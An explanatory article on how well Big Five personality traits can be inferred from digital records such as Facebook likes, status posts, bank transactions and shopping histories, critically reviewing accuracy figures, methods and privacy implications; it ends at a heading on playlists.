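# Inferring Big Five personality traits from behavioural data: how well it works and why it stays weak

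## What are the Big Five, and how is a trait inferred from behaviour?

The Big Five are broad personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Most personality psychologists use them to describe how people differ, and usually measure them with self-report questionnaires. Since the early 2010s, researchers in psychology and computer science have also tried to estimate the traits from records of behaviour, such as the pages people like, the things they buy, the games they play and the calls they make. A company that holds such records could, in principle, estimate someone's personality without that person answering a question.

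### The five traits

Each trait is a dimension, and everybody falls somewhere along it. *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John, Naumann and Soto, 2008) illustrates the traits with everyday acts, taken from 375 undergraduates' reports of how often they did each one. The table gives one act per trait.

| Trait | What it covers | Something high scorers tend to do | Facets |
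|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Breadth and originality of a person's mental life | Learn a thing just because they enjoy learning | Intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity, creative imagination |
| Conscientiousness | Impulse control, planning, keeping to rules | Turn up early or on time | Organisation, productiveness, responsibility |
| Extraversion | Energy, sociability, cheerfulness | Introduce themselves to strangers at a party | Sociability, assertiveness, energy level |
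| Agreeableness | Trust, modesty, concern for others | Console an upset friend | Compassion, respectfulness, trust |
| Neuroticism | Proneness to anxiety, sadness and tension | Get upset when somebody is angry with them | Anxiety, depression, emotional volatility |

The last column lists facets, the narrower traits within each of the five. These fifteen come from the questionnaire presented in Soto and John's *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, which calls neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness". Other questionnaires use different facets, and one widely used inventory has thirty. Facets matter because people with the same broad score can behave very differently. Someone who keeps a spotless desk but misses every deadline may come out as averagely conscientious, and so may someone with a messy desk who meets every deadline. Soto and John describe a trade-off in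 which a broad trait summarises a lot of behaviour and is somewhat related to many outcomes, while a narrow trait more accurately predicts the few behaviours that closely match it.

The Big Five model grew out of the lexical hypothesis, the assumption that people have coined words for most of the differences between people that matter to them socially. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert went through an unabridged English dictionary and extracted almost 18,000 words that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Raymond Cattell started with the 4,500 that named stable traits and reduced them to 35 variables, mainly because more would have been impractical to analyse with the methods of calculation available in the 1940s.

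The calculation was factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that would explain the correlations among many ratings. If raters who call someone organised also tend to call that person thorough and reliable, and seldom careless, then the four words probably reflect one dimension. Cattell thought he had found twelve dimensions. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed eight samples in 1961 and found five, with "nothing more of any consequence". Lewis Goldberg later named these the Big Five, using "big" to mean broad. In 1990 he recovered them from self-ratings on 1,710 adjectives, which largely answered the worry that they were an accident of Cattell's short list.

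The Big Five structure is not perfectly universal. John and colleagues report that in Dutch the fifth factor leans more towards unconventionality than imagination. The structure is also purely descriptive. The five dimensions summarise the words people use about themselves and one another, and researchers in this line of research did not derive them from records of behaviour.

### From answers to a score

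The BFI-2 has 60 short statements, twelve per trait, and the respondent rates each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Half of the statements for each trait describe its low end. The scorer reverses the answers to those statements by subtracting each from 6, then averages the twelve answers for each trait.

Sociability, for example, is scored from four statements. Someone might give "Is outgoing, sociable" a 4 and "Is talkative" a 3, which count as they stand. The same person gives "Tends to be quiet" a 2, which flips to 4, and "Is sometimes shy, introverted" a 4, which flips to 2. The sociability score is (4 + 3 + 4 + 2) ÷ 4 = 3.25. Flipping half the statements guards against the tendency of some people to agree with nearly everything, because they gain on one half and lose the same amount on the other.

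A trait score is a position on a scale, with no point where an introvert turns into an extravert. Scores in a population form a rough bell curve, so most people are near the middle. For this reason, Stachl, Pargent and colleagues (2020), in *Personality Research and Assessment in the Era of Machine Learning*, object to studies that split the scale in two and predict "high" or "low". The split falls where people are most crowded together, so it separates many who hardly differ. Every questionnaire score also contains some random error, so many of these people would fall on the other side if they were tested on another day.

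Most prediction studies treat the self-report score as the true answer. Strictly speaking, then, what their models predict is how people describe themselves.

### What people leave behind

A behavioural trace is any record left by something a person does. Samuel Gosling and colleagues studied two kinds in *A room with a cue* (2002), where observers judged strangers' personalities only from their offices or bedrooms. A poster of a political hero on the office wall is an identity claim, because the occupant put it there to show visitors who he or she is. A heap of unfiled paper under the desk is behavioural residue, a by-product of how the occupant works.

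The distinction between identity claims and residue also applies to digital records. A public like on a social network is at least partly an identity claim, because friends can see it. A bank record is residue, because hardly anyone buys groceries thinking about how the purchase will look on a statement. Many traces are a mixture of both, such as a playlist that its owner has made public. Identity claims might be misleading because they invite flattering self-presentation, but they might also be unusually informative because people design them to communicate something about themselves. Residue is harder to fake, but much of it may have nothing to do with personality.

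### Building a predictor

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate extraversion from phone records. The researcher recruits volunteers who agree to hand over their records and fill in the questionnaire. The researcher needs both to find out which records go with which scores.

A raw phone log is a long list of time-stamped events, which most models can't use directly. Researchers therefore turn it into features, numbers that summarise each person, such as how many different people they phone in a week, how many calls they make at night, and how evenly they spread their time across apps. Some of this takes judgement. For example, researchers usually group apps into categories because too few volunteers use any one app for it to be much help. Stachl and colleagues think that better features often improve predictions more than another algorithm does.

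The next step is to fit a model, a rule that turns features into a predicted score. Linear regression, the simplest common choice, predicts the score as a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Fitting it means choosing the weights that minimise the total squared error. More flexible models, such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, can capture curved relationships and combinations of features, but they need more data to avoid fitting noise.

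The researcher then tests the model out of sample, on people whose data were not used to fit it. Pargent, Schoedel and Stachl (2023), in *Best Practices in Supervised Machine Learning*, give the usual rule of thumb for a single split, which is to fit the model on two thirds of the sample and test it on the remaining third. With the modest samples common in psychology, researchers more often use cross-validation. They divide the sample into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used once for testing.

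Finally, the researcher compares the result with a baseline, the score of a trivial method. For a continuous trait, the usual method is to guess the average for everyone, and for classes it is to guess the most common class. A baseline that uses only age and sex is harder to beat. Phone use differs strongly by age and sex, and both have some relation to personality, so a model can beat the average guess while detecting little more than people's age and sex.

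### How to read the accuracy figures

This invented example has a test set of eight people. The rule for predicting their extraversion comes from an earlier group of volunteers: predicted extraversion = 2.0 + 0.1 × the number of different people phoned in a week.

| Person | People phoned | Predicted score | Questionnaire score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| B | 6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| C | 14 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
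| D | 8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| E | 12 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| F | 6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| G | 12 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| H | 14 | 3.4 | 4.5 |

The correlation, *r*, measures how closely the last two columns move together. For each person, the calculation multiplies the difference between their predicted score and the average prediction by the difference between their questionnaire score and the average questionnaire score. It then divides the sum of these products, 1.1, by the square root of (0.8 × 7.0), where 0.8 and 7.0 are the sums of the squared differences in each column. This gives *r* = 0.46. A value of 1 would mean that the two columns rise together in a perfect linear relation, 0 that they have no linear relation, and −1 that one falls as the other rises in a perfect linear relation. The square of *r*, here 0.22, is the share of variance the columns have in common.

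Variance explained, *R*², is the proportion by which the model reduces the baseline's total squared error. Using the average of 3.0 as the baseline prediction for all eight people gives squared errors that add up to 7.0. The model's add up to 5.6, so *R*² = 1 − 5.6 ÷ 7.0 = 0.20.

The figures 0.22 and 0.20 are close here, but they can be far apart. Adding one point to every prediction leaves *r* at 0.46, because the order and spacing of the predictions stay the same, but it lowers *R*² to −0.94, far worse than guessing the average. Stachl and colleagues point out that which measure matters depends on how the predictions will be used. A recruiter who only wants the top few applicants can still use predictions that are all one point too high.

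Many studies sort people into classes instead. If "high" means a questionnaire score of 3.5 or more, then F, G and H are high scorers. If the model flags everyone with a predicted score of 3.2 or more, it flags C, E, G and H. Two of those four are high scorers, so precision is 2/4, or 0.50. The model flagged two of the three high scorers, so recall is 2/3, or 0.67. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.57.

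Simple baselines do about as well. The model classified five of the eight people correctly, but calling nobody high would also get five right, and calling everyone high would give an F1 of 0.55. The same predictions cut squared error by a fifth, yet they look almost useless when used to classify people as high or not. A different cut-off could easily have made them look good. Unless a study justifies its cut-off in advance, readers cannot rule out that someone chose it because of the result it gave.

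### Why the test needs new people

Suppose the researcher had skipped the earlier volunteers and fitted a model directly to persons A to H, using seven features instead of one. A linear model with seven weights and a constant has eight numbers to adjust and eight scores to match, so it will almost always match them exactly, even if the features are irrelevant, such as shoe size and house number. Both *r* and *R*² would be 1.00, but the model would be useless for predicting a ninth person's score. This is called overfitting, which means that the model has fitted coincidences in the sample along with any real pattern. Larger samples and simpler models reduce the problem, but accuracy measured on the people used for fitting still overstates how well the model will predict the scores of new people.

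A subtler version of this problem can occur even when the researcher splits the sample. In a study with 100 volunteers and 1,000 features unrelated to extraversion, about 45 features will correlate with the scores at 0.2 or more in either direction by chance. If the researcher picks the ten best features using all 100 people and then sets some people aside for testing, the test will overstate accuracy because those people's data influenced the selection. The remedy is to repeat the selection in each round of fitting, without the test people's data. Stachl and colleagues report finding this mistake several times, both in published papers and in manuscripts they reviewed. Readers cannot always detect it. *Ensuring Transparency and Trust in Supervised-Machine-Learning Studies*, a checklist for psychologists, describes "a troubling lack of consistency" in how the field reports such details.

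### Inference as a privacy threat

Everyone in the procedure so far has volunteered, but once the model exists, its owner can run it on anyone whose records yield the same features. Security researchers call this attribute inference, though some papers call it model inversion. In *Inference Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) define it using a person with two public attributes and one that the person does not want to disclose. The attacker estimates the private attribute from the public ones and any other available information. In personality inference, the private attribute is a trait score.

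An attacker does not need to break in to get behavioural data. A social network, a bank or a game studio already holds its users' records, an advertiser may be able to buy some, and a stranger can collect public posts. The attacker also needs a model that infers traits from the target's data, or other people's data and questionnaire scores to build one. The attacker usually wants the results for another purpose, such as choosing which advertisement to show, sifting job applicants, or finding people anxious enough to respond to a frightening message. Refusing to take a personality test does not protect the target, because volunteers have already supplied the answers the method needs.

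Without a questionnaire score for the target, the attacker cannot check the estimate and has to rely on the accuracy measured among the volunteers. Pargent and colleagues stress that this accuracy carries over only if the new people come from the same population and the link between behaviour and trait has not changed since the model was fitted. A model built on students' phones may do noticeably worse on a bank's middle-aged customers. However, a large platform can hold far more data about each person than any academic team, and could run its own questionnaire on a sample of its users.

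## What do social media likes and posts reveal?

The best-known results come from users of one Facebook application, myPersonality. Between 2007 and 2012, roughly 4.5 million people installed it to take psychological tests and share their scores with friends. They agreed to let researchers use their answers anonymously, and tens of thousands also let the application collect their likes or their status messages, the short posts that Facebook shows to a user's whole network. This gave researchers both questionnaire scores and behavioural data for more people than any laboratory could recruit.

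### Predicting traits from likes

In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied 58,466 American users and the 55,814 things they had liked, such as bands, brands, films and jokes. They made a table with a row for each person and a column for each thing, with a 1 where the person had liked it and a 0 where they had not. Only about ten million cells, roughly 0.3% of the table, held a 1, so most likes were too rare to be much use on their own.

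To get round this, Kosinski and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which is related to the factor analysis behind the Big Five. It finds patterns of likes that tend to occur together and gives each person a score on each pattern. They kept the 100 strongest patterns, or components, which reduced each person's record from 55,814 ones and zeros to 100 numbers. They then used linear regression to predict each trait from these numbers. Using ten-fold cross-validation, they compared the predictions with scores from a 20-item questionnaire, which had about four statements per trait.

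The correlation was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and about 0.3 for the other three traits. Some of the associations between likes and traits are hard to explain. For instance, people who liked Hello Kitty tended to be high on openness and low on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. Even one randomly chosen like was slightly informative, and each further like added less than the one before.

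The model predicted some other attributes far more accurately. Given one man and one woman at random, it identified which was which 93% of the time. The figure was 95% for African Americans and white Americans, 88% for gay and straight men, 85% for Democrats and Republicans, and 82% for Christians and Muslims. Users' likes seldom included an obvious clue. Fewer than 5% of the gay users, for example, had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker but more popular signs, such as liking Britney Spears.

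These percentages are the share of pairs, one person from each group, that the model tells apart correctly, not the share of users it classifies correctly. Only 4.3% of the men counted as gay in the data, so calling every man straight would be right 95.7% of the time. Pairs also allow a rough comparison with personality. If trait scores and predictions both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.43 means that the model puts two random people in the right order of openness about 64% of the time, and a correlation of 0.30 means about 60%, compared with 50% by chance. Likes evidently differ much more between men and women than between people high and low in agreeableness.

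Kosinski and colleagues nevertheless judged likes to be "roughly as informative" about openness as the questionnaire score itself, because people who took the questionnaire twice had openness scores that correlated at only 0.50. Likes compare well here largely because that retest correlation is low. Big Five questionnaires usually have retest correlations of 0.65 to 0.85, and for the other traits, predictions from likes correlated with questionnaire scores only about half as strongly as retest scores did.

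### Predicting traits from posts

A second group of researchers studied what myPersonality users had written. Psychologists had mostly analysed language by counting words in categories fixed in advance, such as pronouns or words for positive emotions. *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) instead used whatever appeared in the status messages: single words, emoticons, common phrases such as "happy birthday", and 2,000 topics, which are clusters of words that tend to appear in the same messages. An earlier study described in the paper got correlations of 0.31 to 0.41 with this open-vocabulary approach and 0.21 to 0.29 with fixed categories.

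The method produced 51,060 features per person. Park and colleagues reduced these to 5,106, fitted a regression for each trait on 66,732 people, and tested the models on another 4,824 people. The predictions correlated with self-report scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.42 for extraversion, 0.37 for conscientiousness, and 0.35 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. All these people had written at least 1,000 words, and about 4,100 on average, so the models might do worse on someone who rarely posts.

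The vocabulary behind the estimates mostly makes sense. Predicted extraverts wrote "party" and "stoked", while predicted introverts wrote "computer", "book" and "probably". But the models did not separate the traits well. Predicted conscientiousness and agreeableness correlated at 0.44, compared with 0.17 for the questionnaire scores. Park and colleagues suggest that shared vocabulary is the cause. Words like "great" and "wonderful" go with high scores on both traits and swearing goes with low scores on both, so an estimate of someone's conscientiousness partly reflects how nicely that person talks.

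The models also captured some facets of a trait much better than others. Among 348 people who had taken a 336-item questionnaire, predicted openness correlated at 0.34 with intellect and 0.33 with liberalism, but only 0.12 with adventurousness. Predicted conscientiousness was almost unrelated to cautiousness (0.08). People can express opinions in status messages more easily than they can show that they think before acting.

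Instability does not seem to be the main reason the estimates are weak. When Park and colleagues made separate predictions from consecutive six-month periods of posts, the two sets correlated at 0.70 on average, which is similar to the retest correlations of many questionnaires. Yet the predictions' correlation with self-reports averaged only 0.38. Much of what stays steady in people's writing apparently has little to do with how they fill in a personality questionnaire.

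The agreement that does exist between posts and questionnaire answers could arise because people have the same flattering self-image in mind when producing both. Ratings by friends offer only a partial check, because the raters were Facebook friends who had presumably been reading the posts. The language-based estimates correlated with these ratings at 0.24.

### Do computers judge personality better than friends do?

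*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, January 2015) compared a model that predicted personality from Facebook likes with ratings by people who knew the user. It drew on 86,220 myPersonality users who had answered a 100-item questionnaire. Users could also invite friends and relatives to rate them on a ten-item form, with two statements per trait. The study measured accuracy as the correlation between each judgement and the user's own questionnaire score. This correlation was 0.56 for the model and 0.49 for the friends and relatives.

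The number of likes made a large difference. According to the University of Cambridge's announcement, *Facebook's Infection*, the model needed these numbers to do better than different kinds of human judge:

| Human judge | Likes the model needed |
|---|---|
| Work colleague | 10 |
| Friend or roommate | 70 |
| Parent or sibling | 150 |
| Spouse | 300 |

A few users with many likes pull up the average, so it overstates how well the model would judge a typical user's personality. The announcement said the average user had 227 likes, enough for the model to beat a parent. In the 2013 sample, the mean was 170 but the median was 68, so about half of those users had too few likes for the model to beat even a roommate.

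Youyou and colleagues also tested how well the judgements predicted things outside the questionnaire, including substance use, political attitudes and physical health. The model's estimates did better than the friends' ratings and, for some outcomes, better than users' own questionnaire scores, even though the model had learned only to imitate those scores. However, the 2013 study had already shown that likes directly predict politics and drug use. An openness estimate built from likes may well predict political attitudes because it contains political likes, whether or not these have much to do with openness.

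Park and colleagues found that questionnaire scores usually correlated more strongly with outside measures than personality estimates based on the language of posts did. For example, self-reported extraversion correlated at 0.24 with life satisfaction, while extraversion estimated from posts correlated at 0.13. Self-reports had a significantly stronger correlation in 21 of 70 such comparisons. However, the questionnaire had an advantage because almost all the outside measures were also self-reports.

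The claim that computers beat humans is open to doubt, partly because friends rated each trait with only two statements, which left them little room to express what they knew. In Park and colleagues' study, friends' ratings of 745 users on a form of the same length correlated with self-reports at just 0.32. Studies of acquaintances' judgements often find 0.40 to 0.60, and Park and colleagues think the short form explains the shortfall. Their language-based estimates reached 0.39 for the same users. That lead over the friends was not statistically significant overall, though it was clear for one trait, openness (0.46 against 0.25).

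Friends scored 0.32 in one study and 0.49 in the other, which is also odd because both used the same application and equally short forms. The most likely explanation is that Youyou and colleagues reported corrected correlations, which estimate how strong a correlation would be if the scores contained no random error. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) lists much lower figures for the same study's model, from 0.38 to 0.51 depending on the trait. If 0.56 is a corrected figure, the model's estimates would be less accurate than that in practice.

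Treating self-reports as the true answer also favours the model, which learned to reproduce questionnaire scores from tens of thousands of questionnaires. A friend who rates someone as less agreeable than that person claims to be is counted as wrong, though the friend will sometimes be right. Connelly and Ones (2010), in *An Other Perspective on Personality*, argue that psychologists neglect ratings by family, friends and strangers, which help to explain and predict how personality affects people's lives. Friends also seem to notice things that a model misses. When Park and colleagues averaged the language-based estimate with one friend's rating, agreement with self-reports rose to 0.45, higher than for either alone.

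A larger comparison found human judges more accurate than computers. *Digital data and personality* (2024), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, pooled 534 results from 42 studies of computer prediction and found a correlation of 0.30. For human judges, it pooled ratings of 24,124 people and found correlations from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. It reports both sets of figures as ρ, a symbol psychologists often use for corrected correlations but also for any estimate of a correlation in the whole population. If the figures are corrected, the raw correlations are lower.

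This comparison differs from the 2015 one because the human judges were probably not spouses and siblings. They came from research on personality perception. *Human and Computer Personality Prediction From Digital Footprints* (Hinds and Joinson, 2019) describes how that research turned to what digital traces reveal about a person. Judges in these studies are typically strangers who look at someone's Facebook profile, tweets or selfies, to take examples from *Is Impression Management Through Status Updates Successful?*, a study of Chinese social networks. The humans and computers in the meta-analysis also judged different people from different material, so the gap between them does not show which would judge the same profile better.

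The evidence supports a fairly modest version of the 2015 claim. A model trained on tens of thousands of people, and given 70 or more of someone's likes, can predict that person's self-report scores at least as well as a friend who answers two questions per trait. This does not show that Facebook data gives a better understanding of people than their spouses have.

### Why the pooled estimates differ

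The other meta-analyses found similar correlations. Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, found correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Marengo and Montag looked only at Facebook and found an overall correlation of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.43), although the abstract on the journal's website gives 0.33. Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues (2021), in *Can personality traits be measured analyzing written language?*, found correlations of 0.26 to 0.30 for text.

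| Trait | Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | Posts (Park and colleagues) | Facebook studies pooled (Marengo and Montag) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Much of the difference between the pooled figures comes from what each team counted. Marengo and Montag took only the best-performing model for each trait in each study, which raises their average. *Digital data and personality* has nearly 13 results per study, or between two and three per trait, so it presumably includes weaker models. The teams also drew on different material. Azucar and colleagues included studies that only correlated a trait with a single indicator, such as one measure of activity, while Moreno and colleagues covered text from outside social media.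 Given these differences, 0.30 and 0.34 do not really conflict.

Marengo and Montag found that studies that added demographic information, such as age and sex, had correlations 0.24 higher on average, as did studies that combined several kinds of trace. The individual studies make it doubtful that a company holding everything about its users could therefore do far better than 0.34. Five of them used demographics, and the three with the highest correlations, from 0.48 to 0.77, had only 167, 250 and 537 participants. Marengo and Montag classify two of those three as having no out-of-sample test. The largest of the five, with 3,731 participants, had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.27.

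### How much rests on one data set?

Of the 23 studies that Marengo and Montag pooled, 17 used myPersonality. Many of these reanalysed overlapping groups of people, so their agreement shows that different algorithms find much the same signal in myPersonality, but it provides little evidence about whether the signal is equally strong elsewhere. Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell co-wrote all three famous papers, and Stillwell declared in the first that he received revenue as the owner of myPersonality.

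The users were also unrepresentative of the general population. They were in their mid-twenties on average, more than 60% were women, and all had chosen to take psychological tests and share the results with friends. Such people may express more of their personality in their posts and likes than others do, or they may answer questionnaires more carefully. Either would make the correlations higher than for Facebook users in general.

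The few independent data sets don't settle the matter. One study of 62 people found correlations between −0.16 and 0.28. Another, which used the profile pictures of 89 people, found 0.06 to 0.26, and the study of 537 people mentioned above found 0.61 to 0.77. Marengo and Montag calculated that the choice of data source accounted for almost none of the variation between results. But they had only six sources, and myPersonality was far larger than the other five, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

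Publication bias is another possible problem. If researchers publish small studies only when the results look good, small studies will report higher correlations than large ones. Marengo and Montag found higher correlations in large studies and concluded that large samples produce better models. This is plausible because a model needs many examples to learn how a rare word or an obscure like relates to personality. But comparing small and large studies can't rule out every kind of selection, such as a team trying ten algorithms on the same large data set and reporting only the best one. Moreno and colleagues found that correlations for text varied with the type of publication.

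The large studies give the most reliable results. Six large studies in Marengo and Montag's table report a result for each trait, tested models of likes or language out of sample, and had more than 15,000 participants. Their correlations range from 0.17 to 0.43. All six used myPersonality data, so their results are reliable for its users but much less so for other people.

### Do the results carry over to newer platforms?

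These figures mostly describe Facebook around 2010, when likes were public by default and people wrote about their day in status messages. In 2020, Marengo and Montag noted that younger people preferred Instagram and Snapchat, which revolve around pictures, but only three of the studies they pooled had used pictures. *Digital data and personality* covers a wider range of sources and links data from Facebook, X, the Chinese network Sina Weibo and videos to weaker results.

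*Twenty Years of Personality Computing* (2025), a review of the field, describes recent methods that analyse text, images, speech and social networks, and large language models can now analyse posts without training on questionnaire scores. The old difficulties remain, even with more elaborate methods. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) combined four classifiers to predict users' results on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into 16 types. The combined system got 45% right, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Always guessing the most common type would get more than 6%. In the same work, models trained on Big Five scores were generally better at predicting the Big Five than models trained on types, except for conscientiousness.

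On a video platform, much of the useful data may be how long someone watches each clip. Other users don't see this, so it is closer to behavioural residue than to an identity claim. A service can also record far more viewing times per person than the 68 likes the median user had in 2013. The myPersonality studies cannot show whether this extra data makes up for the loss of deliberate self-expression.

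## What do purchases and playlists reveal?

Bank records are about as close to pure behavioural residue as digital data get. In *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred from Spending?* (2019), Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire asked whether such records reveal more or less about personality than identity claims on social media.

### Predicting traits from bank records

Their data came from a British app that shows users all their bank accounts and credit cards in one place, so each person's records could cover more than one bank. The researchers surveyed 2,193 customers in May 2017 and, with their permission, matched their answers to a year of transactions, about two million in all.

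The app had already sorted purchases into 279 categories, such as supermarkets and furniture stores. Gladstone and colleagues used the share of a person's spending that went to each category, so £500 on books out of £30,000 counted the same as £50 out of £3,000. Raw amounts would have depended a good deal on how rich each person was. They also condensed the names of 658 merchants into 34 topics using a topic model, a method more often used on text. It groups merchants that tend to appear in the same people's records. McDonald's, KFC and Burger King ended up in one topic, and Costa, Starbucks and Caffè Nero in another. Together, the categories and topics gave each person 313 features.

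Random forests, tested with ten-fold cross-validation, predicted the Big Five with an average correlation of 0.15. Openness was lowest at 0.12. At 0.15, the model puts two random people in the right order about 55% of the time. The correlations are low partly because the questionnaire had only two statements per trait, and correcting for this raises the average to 0.21.

The same records predicted two narrower characteristics better, materialism (0.33) and self-control, with an average of 0.30 across the two. The materialism result is less impressive than it looks, because the questionnaire is largely about buying things. One of its three statements is "I like a lot of luxury in my life".

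Most of the links between traits and spending categories are unsurprising. Open people spent more of their money on flights, extraverts on dining and drinking, agreeable people on donations, and conscientious people on savings. Materialistic people spent more on jewellery and less on donations, while people with good self-control paid less in bank charges. More neurotic people spent less on mortgage payments, but spending also depends on a person's stage of life, since few 22-year-olds of any temperament have a mortgage.

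### Does spending reveal more than age and sex?

Gladstone and colleagues also built a model that used only age and sex. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.11 with people's scores across all seven characteristics, compared with 0.19 for the spending model. For agreeableness, age and sex predicted better than a year of bank records did.

A model that combined spending with age and sex reached a correlation of 0.20. Age and sex alone reached 0.11, so spending evidently adds information beyond them, raising the explained variance from roughly 1% to 4%. But adding age and sex to spending barely helped. If the two kinds of information were independent, the combined model should have reached about 0.22. The shortfall is small, and random forests don't combine information perfectly, but it is weak evidence that the spending model was already partly estimating people's age and sex.

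The comparison also overstates spending's advantage over the baseline. The app did not record sex, so the researchers inferred it from first names, which left it unknown for 46% of the sample. Age was missing for about one person in seven. A company that knew both for every customer would have a baseline above 0.11. The averages also include materialism and self-control, which spending predicted best, so its lead is probably smaller for the Big Five alone.

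Age and sex could still be useful alongside spending data, because the same purchase may mean different things for different people. Gladstone and colleagues suggest that buying a lot of jewellery might indicate materialism in a woman but agreeableness in a man, who is more likely to be buying it for someone else.

### Whose spending is it?

The problem with the jewellery example is a general one, because a bank account, unlike a Facebook profile, often covers a whole household. Much of the money goes on groceries and bills, which depend little on personality, and some goes on things that a partner or child wanted.

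Measuring spending as shares of a total also distorts the estimates. Suppose two equally sociable people each spend £150 a month in restaurants and bars. One rents a cheap room and spends £1,000 a month in total, while the other pays a family's mortgage and food bills and spends £3,000. Dining is 15% of the first person's spending and 5% of the second's. A model trained to associate a higher share of spending on dining with extraversion will rate the second person as less extraverted. If the second person's partner usually pays at restaurants, the estimate will be lower still.

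This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. If spending on necessities hides the effect of personality, the model should do worse for people with little left over after paying for them. But Gladstone and colleagues found no significant effect of income or total spending on the size of the errors. Predictions were slightly worse for people in deprived areas, but age, income, total spending and deprivation together explained less than 1% of the variation in error. A more direct test would compare people who live alone with people who share their bills.

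Bank records also show where money went but not what it bought, so a payment to Amazon could be for drain cleaner or a book of poetry. Amazon was the second most common merchant in the British data, after the supermarket chain Tesco, and PayPal was the fourth.

### Do more data and richer features help?

A few months of a person's transactions provide most of the information this method can extract. The average correlation across the seven characteristics was 0.15 with one month of records and 0.19 with either six months or the full year.

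Yearly totals may have been too crude because they ignore when people spend. An impulsive person might buy in bursts without spending an unusual share on anything. Tovanich, Centellegher and colleagues, including Gladstone and Matz, tested this in *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns* (2021), using the records of 1,306 bank customers. They added measures of how variable and bursty a person's spending was, how widely it ranged across categories, and how much its pattern changed over time. Materialism and self-control were again the easiest traits to predict. Among the Big Five, only extraversion and neuroticism reached what the researchers considered reasonable accuracy, and they concluded that inferring an individual's traits remains difficult even with such a comprehensive set of features.

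A larger study with a better questionnaire found much the same result. Ramon, Farrokhnia and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Psychological Profiling from Digital Footprints*, used 4.5 million transactions from 6,408 users of an American savings app, with 578 features per person and a questionnaire that had six statements per trait instead of two. They trained one model to pick out the top third on each trait and another to pick out the bottom third, then did the same for the facets. Given one person from the target third and one from the rest, the random forests correctly identified the person from the target third 59% of the time on average, with a range of 53% to 64%, where chance is 50%. If scores and predictions follow bell curves, 59% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2, close to the corrected figure from the British data. Matz co-wrote all three of these studies, but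 the American and British users were different people with different banks, so the agreement is stronger evidence than it would be within a single data set.

Ramon and colleagues found conscientiousness and neuroticism easiest to predict, and agreeableness and openness hardest. Among facets, the models were best at identifying highly productive people and worst at identifying people with little aesthetic sensitivity. In the Facebook results, by contrast, openness was the most predictable trait. Ramon and colleagues suggest that residue better reveals traits related to how people manage themselves, while identity claims better reveal traits people show to others. The difference for openness may have a simpler explanation. Likes identify specific bands or films, but a spending category such as "books" includes both literary novels and puzzle collections.

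*Humans’ psychological traits classification from their spending categories using artificial intelligence algorithms* (Gowda and Ramachandra, 2025) reports 99% accuracy for a neural network and 100% for decision trees. These results don't contradict the findings above, because they have no bearing on whether spending reveals personality. The study used three months of transactions from about 1,200 people, none of whom had taken a personality test. Gowda and Ramachandra made the trait labels from the spending data, by sorting people into low, medium and high on measures such as the number of transactions and the variety of categories. They then trained models to predict the labels from the same kind of measures, so the models learned the labelling rule, and decision trees are particularly good at learning such rules.

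### What can an online shop infer?

Shops can see which individual products a customer buys, while banks can't. *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025) shows that Amazon purchases can be used to infer customers' sex, age and race, whether they have diabetes, and whether they use alcohol, cigarettes or marijuana. Several of these are easier to infer than personality because people with diabetes, for example, buy things that hardly anyone else needs, while no product is only for agreeable people.

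An online shop can also record what customers looked at and rejected. In *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, Chen, Lu and three colleagues at the bank JPMorganChase (2026) tried to use this information. They had browsing records from 46 Amazon shoppers, averaging about 275 actions each, and copies of the pages the shoppers saw. For each action, a large language model listed the options on the page and proposed reasons for the shopper's choice. It then wrote seven personality sketches that could explain the whole record and scored each on the five traits. The final estimate was a weighted average of these scores, pulled towards published population averages where the evidence looked weak. Processing one shopper's data cost about $79.

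The estimates correlated with self-reports at 0.10 on average (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.26), so the true figure could easily be zero. They were off by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. Predicting the published population averages for everyone gave an error of 0.84, and predicting the average of these 46 people gave 0.66. That last baseline requires questionnaire scores from similar shoppers, which Amazon could get by running a survey.

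When the model inferred the traits from a single sketch, it did worse than a simple baseline, with an error of 0.95 and a correlation of about zero. Chen and colleagues blame stereotypes, such as treating every careful shopper as an anxious introvert. Much of the improvement from their full method may therefore come from making the model's guesses less extreme, which reduces the average error even when the guesses contain little information.

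### What can a stranger learn from playlists?

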